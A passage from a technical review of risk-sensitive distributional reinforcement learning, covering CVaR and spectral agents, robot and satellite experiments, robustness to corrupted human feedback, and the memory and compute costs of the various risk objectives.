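Moghimi and Ku built an agent, QR-SRM, that maximises a static spectral risk measure, a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. Its state includes the stock and the current discount. In each round of training, the agent turns the quantiles it has learned for the starting state into a utility function that penalises shortfalls below them. It then learns the best policy for that function, which gives it new quantiles for the next round.

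Moghimi and Ku prove that the score never falls from one round to the next, but this doesn't guarantee the best policy. In the earlier two-step example with a possible first loss of 20, a run that starts by always taking the risk would get stuck at a threshold of 10, the lower of the score's two peaks. A full search over thresholds avoids this problem for CVaR, but Moghimi and Ku consider it impractical for a spectral measure, which has many thresholds.

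They tested the agent only in simulation. In one task, it traded an asset whose price tends to drift back to an average, and in another, it landed a spacecraft in gusty wind. The table compares several goals, using CVaR at a level of 0.2 to measure the tail.

| Agent and goal | Trading: mean | Trading: CVaR | Landing: mean | Landing: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, mean | 1.40 | −1.76 | 32.7 | −24.8 |
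| QR-SRM, mean | 1.43 | −1.36 | 27.4 | −8.1 |
| QR-SRM, CVaR at 0.2 | 0.56 | −0.21 | 22.3 | −13.5 |
| QR-SRM, half mean and half CVaR at 0.2 | 1.11 | −0.68 | 31.7 | −2.9 |
| Best CVaR at each step, level 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.17 | 18.5 | −18.8 |

In trading, QR-SRM's mean return was about 60% lower when it maximised CVaR instead of the mean, but the average of its worst fifth of outcomes improved from −1.36 to −0.21. With the mixed goal, it kept more than three quarters of the mean return and achieved over half of that improvement. The last row shows the usual method that Lim and Malik criticised. Its worst outcomes were slightly better than the static agent's, but the difference is no larger than the normal variation between training runs.

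In the landing task, the agent that maximised CVaR did worse on CVaR than the same network trained to maximise the mean. Moghimi and Ku suggest that it suffered from the blindness to success that Greenberg and colleagues described, since an agent that optimises only for bad outcomes learns little from good landings. Giving half the weight to the mean seems to have fixed the problem. But the CVaRs in the table had standard deviations of about 15 to 32 across training runs, and five runs per agent are too few to establish the ranking.

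A spectral agent's caution changes during a run, and Moghimi and Ku show how to calculate the change from the learned distributions. Each CVaR in the mix has a quantile at the start. In a later state, its new level is the probability that the total return will end at or below that quantile, with a small correction if returns jump between values. In their example, an agent starts with 70% of its weight on CVaR at level 0.4 and 30% on CVaR at level 0.8. Depending on the state it reaches next, the levels become 0.5 and 0.87, or 0.25 and 0.7. An owner can use these figures to understand a finished policy, but planning with them is unsafe for the reason Hau and colleagues gave when they refuted the risk-level recursion.

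### Choosing which satellites to inspect

Abdin (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to plan a simulated 25-day mission. A spacecraft starts at one of five objects in low orbit and can inspect up to four others if time allows. Each object has a value between 1 and 4. Some are tumbling or otherwise dangerous to approach, and inspecting one of these fails with probability 0.15. A failure subtracts 8 from the agent's reward, while a success adds the object's value plus a premium of 2.5.

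The agent learns 200 quantiles of the return for each possible next target and picks the target with the highest mean minus λ times the variance. Inspecting a dangerous object worth 2.5 gives a reward of either 5 or −8, with a mean of 3.05 and a variance of about 21.5. A risk-neutral agent chooses this object over a safe one of the same value. With λ at 0.1, the dangerous object's score drops to 0.9 and the agent chooses the safe one.

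Abdin trained three agents at each setting and tested them all on the same 4000 missions. The table also includes a planner that picks a reachable target at random.

| Policy | Mean return | Variance | 0.1 quantile | Chance of a negative total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.01 | 34.0 | −1.99 | 13.1% |
| λ = 0 (risk-neutral) | 8.96 | 42.3 | −1.21 | 12.9% |
| λ = 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 0.02 | 10.0% |
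| λ = 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 2.42 | 7.5% |

The most cautious agent gave up about a quarter of its mean total and reduced the chance of a negative total by about 40%. It earned less on average than random choice. Caution might have lowered the mean less if the spacecraft could stop early, but the rules require it to keep inspecting while any target is within reach.

This is a clean test of the goal, because only λ differs between the agents. It is weaker evidence for learning distributions. A failed inspection changes the reward but not where the spacecraft can go next, so the best plan is a fixed order of visits. The means and variances of separate inspections add up, and there are at most 24 orders to compare. Abdin used this to calculate the highest possible mean, 9.60. A planner given the probabilities could score every order the same way for any λ, without a neural network. Learning becomes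 more useful with many targets, when listing all the orders takes too long.

At similar variance, the cautious agents also had fewer negative totals than Abdin's exactly calculated policies. But the two had different objectives, so this doesn't mean that learning beat exact planning. The exact policies minimised variance across all missions, including differences between rich and poor ones, while the learned agents penalised only the uncertainty remaining within a mission. The agents also had plenty of failures to learn from, because the failure rate was 15%, far above the risky action's one in a thousand.

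### Robots outside the simulator

A few studies used real machines. In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) trained the four-legged robot ANYmal in simulation and then tested it on real steps. Its network learned quantiles of the return and weighted them with the Wang measure, a distortion measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes without ignoring good ones. At the most cautious setting used in training, this measure would treat the risky action's disaster as about 56 times more likely than it is. The setting is an input to the policy, so an operator can make the robot more or less cautious while it walks.

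Schneider and colleagues made 45 attempts in all. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

| Setting | 27 cm step: refused, failed, succeeded | 41 cm step: refused, failed, succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2, 4, 2 | 6, 1, 0 |
| Neutral | 1, 6, 1 | 0, 7, 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0, 3, 5 | 0, 7, 0 |

The cautious robot was right to refuse the high step, which it did not climb under any setting. On the lower step, the risk-seeking robot had the most successes and the fewest failures, perhaps because it committed to the climb. With seven or eight attempts per setting, chance could plausibly explain every difference except the refusals on the high step. The experiment shows that the risk setting changes a real robot's behaviour, but not that caution reliably makes it safer.

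Schneider and colleagues also compared their method in simulation with two agents that adjusted caution by changing the reward. One varied the reward for following speed commands, and at its most cautious setting the robot stopped walking. Both agents received less reward than those with learned distributions, and CVaR did worse than the Wang measure. The researchers suggest that CVaR made training less stable because it discards the better outcomes in the distribution. However, they trained only one policy per method for this comparison.

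The best evidence of fewer accidents on hardware comes from a one-tenth-scale car that learned to drive fast over rough ground. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) trained the car in the real world, where every crash could damage it and someone had to reset it. Several networks each learned a return distribution, and the agent maximised the CVaR of the pooled distribution. Pooling lowers the CVaR of actions on which the networks disagree, so the agent is less likely to choose them. If one network predicts a guaranteed return of 10 and another predicts a guaranteed return of 0, their separate CVaRs at a level of 0.5 average 5, but the pooled distribution's CVaR is 0.

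The car also began with tight limits on its actions, which the agent relaxed as the networks' uncertainty fell. Stachowicz and Levine report final speeds more than 10% higher, less than half as many failures during training, and almost no failures at high speed. In the real world, they compared their method with an earlier fast-driving method that didn't account for safety while it learned, so the gain comes from caution, pooled networks and action limits together. Their tests with parts removed suggest that each one helped.

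Both robots applied the risk measure to the remaining return in each state, so neither optimised the static risk of a whole run. Stachowicz and Levine chose this approach because a policy that ignores past rewards is easier to learn. A method can evidently reduce accidents in practice without finding the optimal policy for any standard definition of risk.

Caution also helped another real four-legged robot, although this one didn't learn distributions. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a Unitree Go2 to maximise its average return while keeping CVaR, estimated from sampled returns, above a limit. On an unfamiliar ramp, the robot succeeded 70% of the time with a CVaR level of 0.25, 55% with a level of 0.05, and 30% when trained on the mean alone. On turf that hid soft cones, the success rates were 60%,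 85% and 55%, in the same order. Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials for each, but most of the percentages don't match a whole number of successes out of 15, so the exact counts are unclear.

The Go2 had trained on flat ground, so the ramp and the turf tested it in conditions missing from training. This kind of test fits the reweighting form of CVaR, which guards against underestimated dangers. But the protection was uneven across eight simulated disturbances. The most cautious policy had nearly twice the mean and CVaR of the ordinary policy in two cases, while the ordinary policy did better in two others. On the real ramp, the most cautious robot sometimes didn't climb at all.

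Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, try to avoid choosing a risk level in advance. Their agent learns quantiles and, once deployed, scores each action under the least favourable weighting from a set of plausible ones. They report fewer collisions and more completed trips across simulated environments and several vehicle platforms. However, training approaches the policy with the highest mean return, so the learned quantiles describe what happens if the agent later behaves in a risk-neutral way, although the deployed agent will also be cautious at its next decision.

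### Learning the distribution of costs

The studies described so far put rewards and losses on one scale, but *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) separates them. Its agent learns average rewards and a full distribution of safety costs, and it receives a penalty that rises when the worst costs exceed a limit. The agent was tested on ten simulated robot tasks, with five training runs each, and had the lowest average safety cost on seven, including one tie.

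One of the rival agents also learned a cost distribution and used CVaR, so these two features can't explain the new agent's whole advantage. A more direct test varied the new agent's risk level. At a level of 1, which considers only the average cost, the agent often hovered around the cost limit or exceeded it. Lower levels reduced its costs while its rewards stayed competitive. The network and the learned distribution were the same at every level, so the improvement came from focusing on the tail of the cost distribution.

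Keswani and colleagues don't fully trust the learned tail, however. They adjust the penalty using the worst costs in recent episodes, because it would otherwise be too low if the network underestimated risk early in training. They report average costs, which don't show how bad the worst episodes were. In a driving simulator with a very strict limit on collisions and leaving the road, every method they tested exceeded the limit.

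### Why learning a distribution can raise the average

Some of the best-known agents with learned distributions provide no evidence about avoiding disasters, because they maximised the mean return. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman et al., 2022) describes a racing agent of this kind that beat top human players. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving agent whose designers emphasise safety, but it also learns the distribution of returns and maximises the mean, plus a bonus for varied behaviour.

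Researchers disagree about why learning a distribution helps these agents. The driving paper attributes the benefit to more accurate value estimates. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one it has overestimated, and learning a distribution is supposed to reduce this error. Stachowicz and Levine attribute the benefit to better internal features, the patterns a network learns to recognise. Both explanations fit Lyle and colleagues' finding that learning a distribution gave no benefit in small tasks where the agent could store every value in a table.

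In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother and colleagues (2024) proposed that the benefit comes mainly from how the network is trained. C51 learns by classification, treating its 51 possible returns as bins, whereas an ordinary network learns by reducing the squared error of a single number. Farebrother and colleagues kept the classification but dropped the return distribution, spreading each estimated mean over nearby bins in a fixed bell shape and training the network to predict the result. This agent did better than C51 on Atari games, which suggests that classification matters more to C51's success than knowing how returns vary.

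This can't be the whole explanation, because QR-DQN also improved on ordinary agents and it learns quantiles by regression, without any bins. Learning a distribution also doesn't always help. Schneider and colleagues' walking agent scored 27.62 when trained to maximise the mean, while the same algorithm without distributions scored 27.86, with ten training runs each.

The dispute matters to a designer worried about disasters because an agent can gain the learning benefit even when its stored probabilities are useless for judging risk. In Farebrother and colleagues' method, the designer chooses the width of the bell shape. A network trained this way on the risky action would learn a smooth hump around the mean of 8.99, with no separate outcome at −1000. High scores in games are therefore no reason to trust the lower tail of a learned distribution.

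### Learning from human comparisons

Nobody can write down a reward for a good answer from a language model, so developers commonly show people pairs of answers, fit a reward model to their preferences, and then train the language model to earn a high reward. A language model trained to maximise the average reward could still occasionally give a terrible answer. Maximising CVaR would focus training on the answers with the lowest rewards, but it would also make errors in those rewards more damaging.

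Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyse what happens if someone deliberately reverses some of the comparisons. Their agent tries to maximise static CVaR. It receives one comparison per episode, between what it just did and a fixed reference, and an attacker may reverse at most $C$ of them over $K$ episodes. With known transition probabilities, they prove that the agent's total loss of CVaR compared with the best policy is at most of the order of

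$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha}$$

up to smaller terms, where $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward and $\kappa$ reflects how strongly people's choices respond to differences in reward. Lowering alpha from 1 to 0.05 multiplies the term for ordinary learning by about 4.5 and the term for reversed comparisons by 20. The attacker does more harm because CVaR can give a single bad trajectory up to 1/alpha times its normal weight.

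The algorithm limits the damage by giving less weight to comparisons that involve poorly understood features. It sets each weight before it receives the person's answer, so no single reversed answer can change the estimated reward much. The agent also tracks the stock, as Bäuerle and Ott's planner does.

Ni and Lai's evidence is mostly theoretical. Their experiments use a small artificial task in which the agent picks one of nine options and chance then produces one of four outcomes. With alpha at 0.2 and an attacker who could reverse 20 of 6000 comparisons, their weighted method had a total loss of about 2600 to 2700 across four kinds of attack. Without the weights, the loss was about 5370 to 5500, and it was higher in all ten paired trials. A simpler agent that ignored the possibility of attack sometimes lost less than either, but its error margins became unreliable. When the attacker could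 reverse 80 comparisons, those margins missed the true reward at some point during training in all ten trials.

These experiments involve no language model or human judges. The reward depends on only two known features, and the planner finds the best policy by checking every option. A language model chooses among an enormous number of possible answers, and the features that make an answer harmful are largely unknown, so neither the guarantee nor the measured gains carry over directly to language models.

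## What does tracking distributions cost, and when is a cheaper method enough?

An agent that tracks return distributions stores tens or hundreds of numbers for each action, while a risk-neutral agent stores one, and it does more computation at every update. This extra memory and computation is unnecessary for some cautious goals, because a planner can reach exactly the same policy with one number per state and action.

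### Memory and time in tree search

In Trinh and colleagues' experiments, CATSO used 25 to 100 atoms per action, depending on the task, and PATSO kept at most 32 to 128 particles. An ordinary search stores two numbers for each action, an average and a visit count. CATSO with 100 atoms stores about 100 counters and the two ends of its grid. PATSO with 128 particles stores 256 numbers, a value and a weight for each particle. At eight bytes per number, a tree with 100,000 edges needs 1.6 MB for ordinary search, about 82 MB for CATSO and about 205 MB for PATSO.

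The computation needed to choose an action is proportional to the number of atoms, because both planners draw a random weight for each atom. With four actions and 100 atoms each, a planner makes 400 random draws at every state it visits, while UCT calculates four simple scores. These draws may take up most of the search time in a grid world, where a simulated step takes a few table lookups, but they take up very little of it when each step requires a slow physics calculation.

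Trinh and colleagues measured peak memory and search time for different numbers of atoms and particles. Both rose with the size of the representation, most steeply for PATSO without a particle cap. Planning performance changed little, although very small grids were sometimes too coarse and raising the particle cap brought diminishing gains. They recommend moderate sizes, but disasters were frequent in their tasks, so a task with rarer ones may need more atoms. The number of atoms also needs tuning. Tuning took about three hours per environment on a desktop processor, compared with two hours for the final evaluation.

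### Larger networks

In a neural network, learning a distribution mainly enlarges the last layer. DQN has one output per action, C51 has 51 and QR-DQN usually has 200. For an Atari game with 18 actions, that means 918 or 3,600 outputs instead of 18. With 512 units in the last hidden layer, QR-DQN has about 3.5 million weights, compared with DQN's 1.7 million. During training, QR-DQN also compares every current quantile with every quantile of the next state, which makes 40,000 comparisons per observed step instead of one. Graphics processors do these in parallel, so training time rises by far less than a factor of 40,000.

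The size of the last layer becomes a serious problem when there are many actions. A robot with 12 joints and three settings per joint has 531,441 combined actions, for which C51 would need about 27 million outputs. In *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (2022), networks that scored every combination ran out of memory immediately on a four-legged robot task when trained to predict distributions, but networks that scored each joint separately did not.

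Many robot-control agents use one network to pick actions and another, the critic, to estimate returns. Having the critic estimate quantiles adds little training time. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) reports that 1000 training steps on a simulated walking robot took 9.5 seconds for an ordinary agent, 13.9 seconds for one with larger networks, and 14.1 seconds for one with two quantile critics. Five quantile critics took 32.4 seconds, so the size and number of the networks affected training time much more than the quantiles did. In *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a quantile critic slowed training by about 20%.

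More flexible representations of the return distribution take more time and memory. In *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026), implicit quantile networks took 18% more time than an ordinary critic. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics* (2026), a million steps on one simulated robot took 3 hours with an ordinary critic, 4 with an implicit quantile network, and 7 with a critic that generates each sample return in several stages. *Path-Coupled Bellman Flows for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two methods that learn continuous distributions used about 60 GB of graphics memory, compared with 12 to 14 GB for ordinary critics, and took about two and a half times as long to train.

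These figures don't include the computation needed to represent very rare losses. The walking-robot study used 25 quantiles per critic and found that 15 or more gave the same learning curves. But representing the risky action's one-in-a-thousand disaster takes at least 500 quantiles, which would mean 250,000 comparisons per step in QR-DQN.

### The price of stock

A planner for static CVaR doesn't have to store distributions, but it must track the stock, so its table needs a separate entry for each stock value in every state-action pair. Muni and colleagues' crater grid has 20 squares and four actions, so a planner that maximises the mean stores 80 numbers. Their planner uses 5000 stock values and stores 400,000 numbers, which take up only 3.2 MB. With the same number of stock values, a problem with a million states and four actions would need 160 GB.

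Computing time grows by the same factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the planner needs about 110 rounds of updates before the largest change falls below its stopping limit of 0.0001. That is 44 million updates, compared with about 9000 for the mean.

Even with 5000 stock values, the guarantee is loose. The stock runs from −110 to 110, so the grid spacing is 0.044, and Muni and colleagues' bound allows an error of about 8 in CVaR at a level of 0.05. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 would take about 40,000 stock values. In their tests, though, the upper and lower estimates moved closer together as the grid became finer.

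### Data usually costs more

An agent that has to learn from experience is usually limited more by data than by computing. It needs about 400 times as many trials to estimate the risky action's CVaR at 0.05 as to estimate its mean with the same precision, while a quantile critic may slow training by 20%.

Optimising for tail risk requires the extra trials, whether or not the agent stores distributions. An agent that stores one number per action still needs them if that number is a CVaR. An agent that learns distributions but maximises the mean can choose well with fewer trials, although its tail estimates will be poor. A simpler representation therefore saves memory and computing time but rarely data. If the planner already has the transition probabilities, it needs only computation, not trials.

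### Exponential utility with one number per state

Entropic risk is the easiest cautious goal to compute. Without discounting, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \max_a \Bigl\{ -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-\beta\,[\,r(s,a) + V(s')\,]} \Bigr\}$$

The planner converts each possible result into an exponential, averages the exponentials and converts the average back into a return.

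In the earlier example, a first step earns 2 and leads to the safe action with probability 0.6 and the risky one with probability 0.4. With β at 0.001 and no discounting, the two next states are worth 5 and 8.256, so the totals are 7 and 10.256. The average of exp(−β × total) is 0.6 × 0.99302 + 0.4 × 0.98980 = 0.99173, which converts back to a score of 8.30, compared with a mean return of 8.60. The planner would get the same score from the full distribution of returns (7, 12 and −998), but it doesn't need to build that distribution.

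*Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (Liang and Luo, 2024) shows how much memory this can save. If an agent may move to any of $S$ states at each of $H$ steps, an exact return distribution can contain on the order of $S^{H-1}$ different returns, which is a billion for ten states and ten steps. Liang and Luo replace each distribution with one that has only two possible returns, so their learning algorithm needs time and memory of the same order as methods that store single numbers. Two returns are enough because their probabilities only have to encode one entropic score.

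A very cautious agent can still need a lot of data. Liang and Luo's bound on regret includes a factor that grows exponentially with β times the range of returns. For the risky action's range of 1010, getting the same guarantee as for the mean takes about 24 times as many episodes when β is 0.0026, and nearly six million times as many when β is 0.01. These figures come from a worst-case guarantee, so an agent may need far fewer episodes.

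### Choosing the coefficient

Few owners can interpret β, so Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing it in advance. In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, they prove that the best policy stays the same over whole ranges of β and that, when it changes, it typically does so in only one state at one time step. Their planner finds every policy that is best for some β. The owner can then pick from this finite list using a more familiar measure, such as CVaR or the chance of falling below a threshold.

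The list may not contain the best policy for that measure. In the earlier two-step example with a possible first loss of 20, the entropic planner ignores past rewards, so for risk-averse values of β its list has only two policies. One always takes the risk, for β below about 0.0026, and the other always plays safe, for β above it. At a CVaR level of 0.05, the better of the two has a CVaR of −11, while a planner with stock achieves −7.8. At a level of 0.5, the best policy overall is to always take the risk, which is on the list.

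The owner's choice also depends on how they score the list. Marthe and colleagues use EVaR as a quick substitute for CVaR, and they note that such bounds are more accurate when tails are light. At a level of 0.25, an owner who selects by EVaR would take the safe 5, while one who calculates CVaR for each listed policy would take the risk.

With discounting, β shrinks at every step, so the planner needs a separate table for each step. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) cites Jaquette's 1976 proof that, with finitely many states, the optimal policy eventually stops changing. If the policy stopped changing after 50 steps on the crater grid, the planner would store 4000 numbers, a hundredth of what static CVaR needs. Nested entropic risk keeps β constant, so it needs no extra tables, and *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that at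 least one optimal policy then depends only on the state.

### Nested CVaR from next-state values

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can also optimise nested CVaR with one number per state. In the example above, the state with the risky action makes up the entire worst 5%, so the starting state has a value of 2 − 10.2 = −8.2 at a level of 0.05. This calculation uses a distribution over the next states, which the planner can then discard. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) gives general conditions under which such backward planning finds the best policy.

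Tree search usually has to estimate the probabilities, but it could do so by counting how often each outcome follows an action. It could then calculate CVaR from those counts and the current values of the next states. In Trinh and colleagues' Autonomous Vehicle task, each road has at most three possible costs, so three counters could replace CATSO's 100 atoms. The planner could also use its latest value for each next state, whereas CATSO's stored results include estimates from early in the search. Trinh and colleagues didn't test this design, and it would save little memory when nearly every simulation reaches a new state.

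The low cost doesn't make nested CVaR a good substitute for static CVaR. Marthe and colleagues call the approximation "usually quite poor".

### Penalties and limits for a known disaster

If the designer can identify the disaster in advance, a larger penalty for it may be enough. Each extra point of penalty lowers the risky action's mean return by 0.001, so an extra penalty above 3990, on top of the original −1000, makes a risk-neutral agent choose the safe action, which returns 5. The planner still stores only one average per action.

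The designer can instead limit the probability of disaster. The agent then needs two averages, one for reward and one for how often disaster happens. With a limit of one in 2000, the best policy takes the risky action half the time. A fixed penalty can't reliably produce this mixture, because the agent always takes the risk if the penalty is below 3990, never takes it if the penalty is higher, and is indifferent at exactly 3990.

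Averages are enough here because the disaster happens at most once, so its probability describes the whole distribution. More detail is needed when costs can build up and the limit applies to the worst runs, because an average cost of 1 could mean a cost of 1 in every run or 100 in one run out of 100. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) keeps costs separate from rewards but still learns quantiles for both, because costs are rare and the tails matter. Penalties and limits also protect only against disasters the designer anticipated.

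### Testing a finished policy

Someone who only wants to know how badly a policy can turn out can simulate it after planning. Muni and colleagues ran each finished policy 10,000 times to estimate its CVaR. For CVaR at the 0.05 level, a program only has to keep the worst 500 returns.

The number of runs matters more than the memory. In 10,000 runs, the risky action produces about ten disasters, and the estimate of its CVaR at 0.05, whose true value is −10.2, has a standard error of about 6.4. A million runs reduce the standard error to about 0.64. With only 200 runs, the number Trinh and colleagues used for each seed, there is an 82% chance of seeing no disaster.

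Simulation can also help choose between policies. A designer can plan with several penalties or several values of β, simulate each resulting policy and keep the one with the best CVaR. But this only compares the candidates and can't improve on them, so it would never find the best policy in the two-step example.

### Matching the storage to the goal

Full distributions are most useful when the owner hasn't settled on a goal and wants to compare known policies under several possible goals. If only the CVaR level is undecided, Muni and colleagues' table already covers every level, and Marthe and colleagues' list does the same for β.

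The table below compares the options on the crater grid. The last column describes a scalar method, which stores one number per state-action pair and keeps no record of past rewards.

| Goal | What the agent must store | Numbers stored on the crater grid | What a scalar method would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | An average for each action | 80 | Nothing |
| Exponential utility | An entropic score for each action, with a separate set for each step if it discounts | 80, or 80 per step | Nothing without discounting; with discounting, the correct change in caution over time |
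| Nested CVaR | A nested score for each action, plus transition probabilities or outcome counts | 80, plus the probabilities | Nothing if the probabilities are known |
| Static CVaR | A score for each action at every stock level | 400,000 | The ability to act differently after gains and losses |
| Not yet fixed | A return distribution for each action under each policy of interest | 40,000 per policy with 500 quantiles | The ability to rescore a policy without new planning or simulation |
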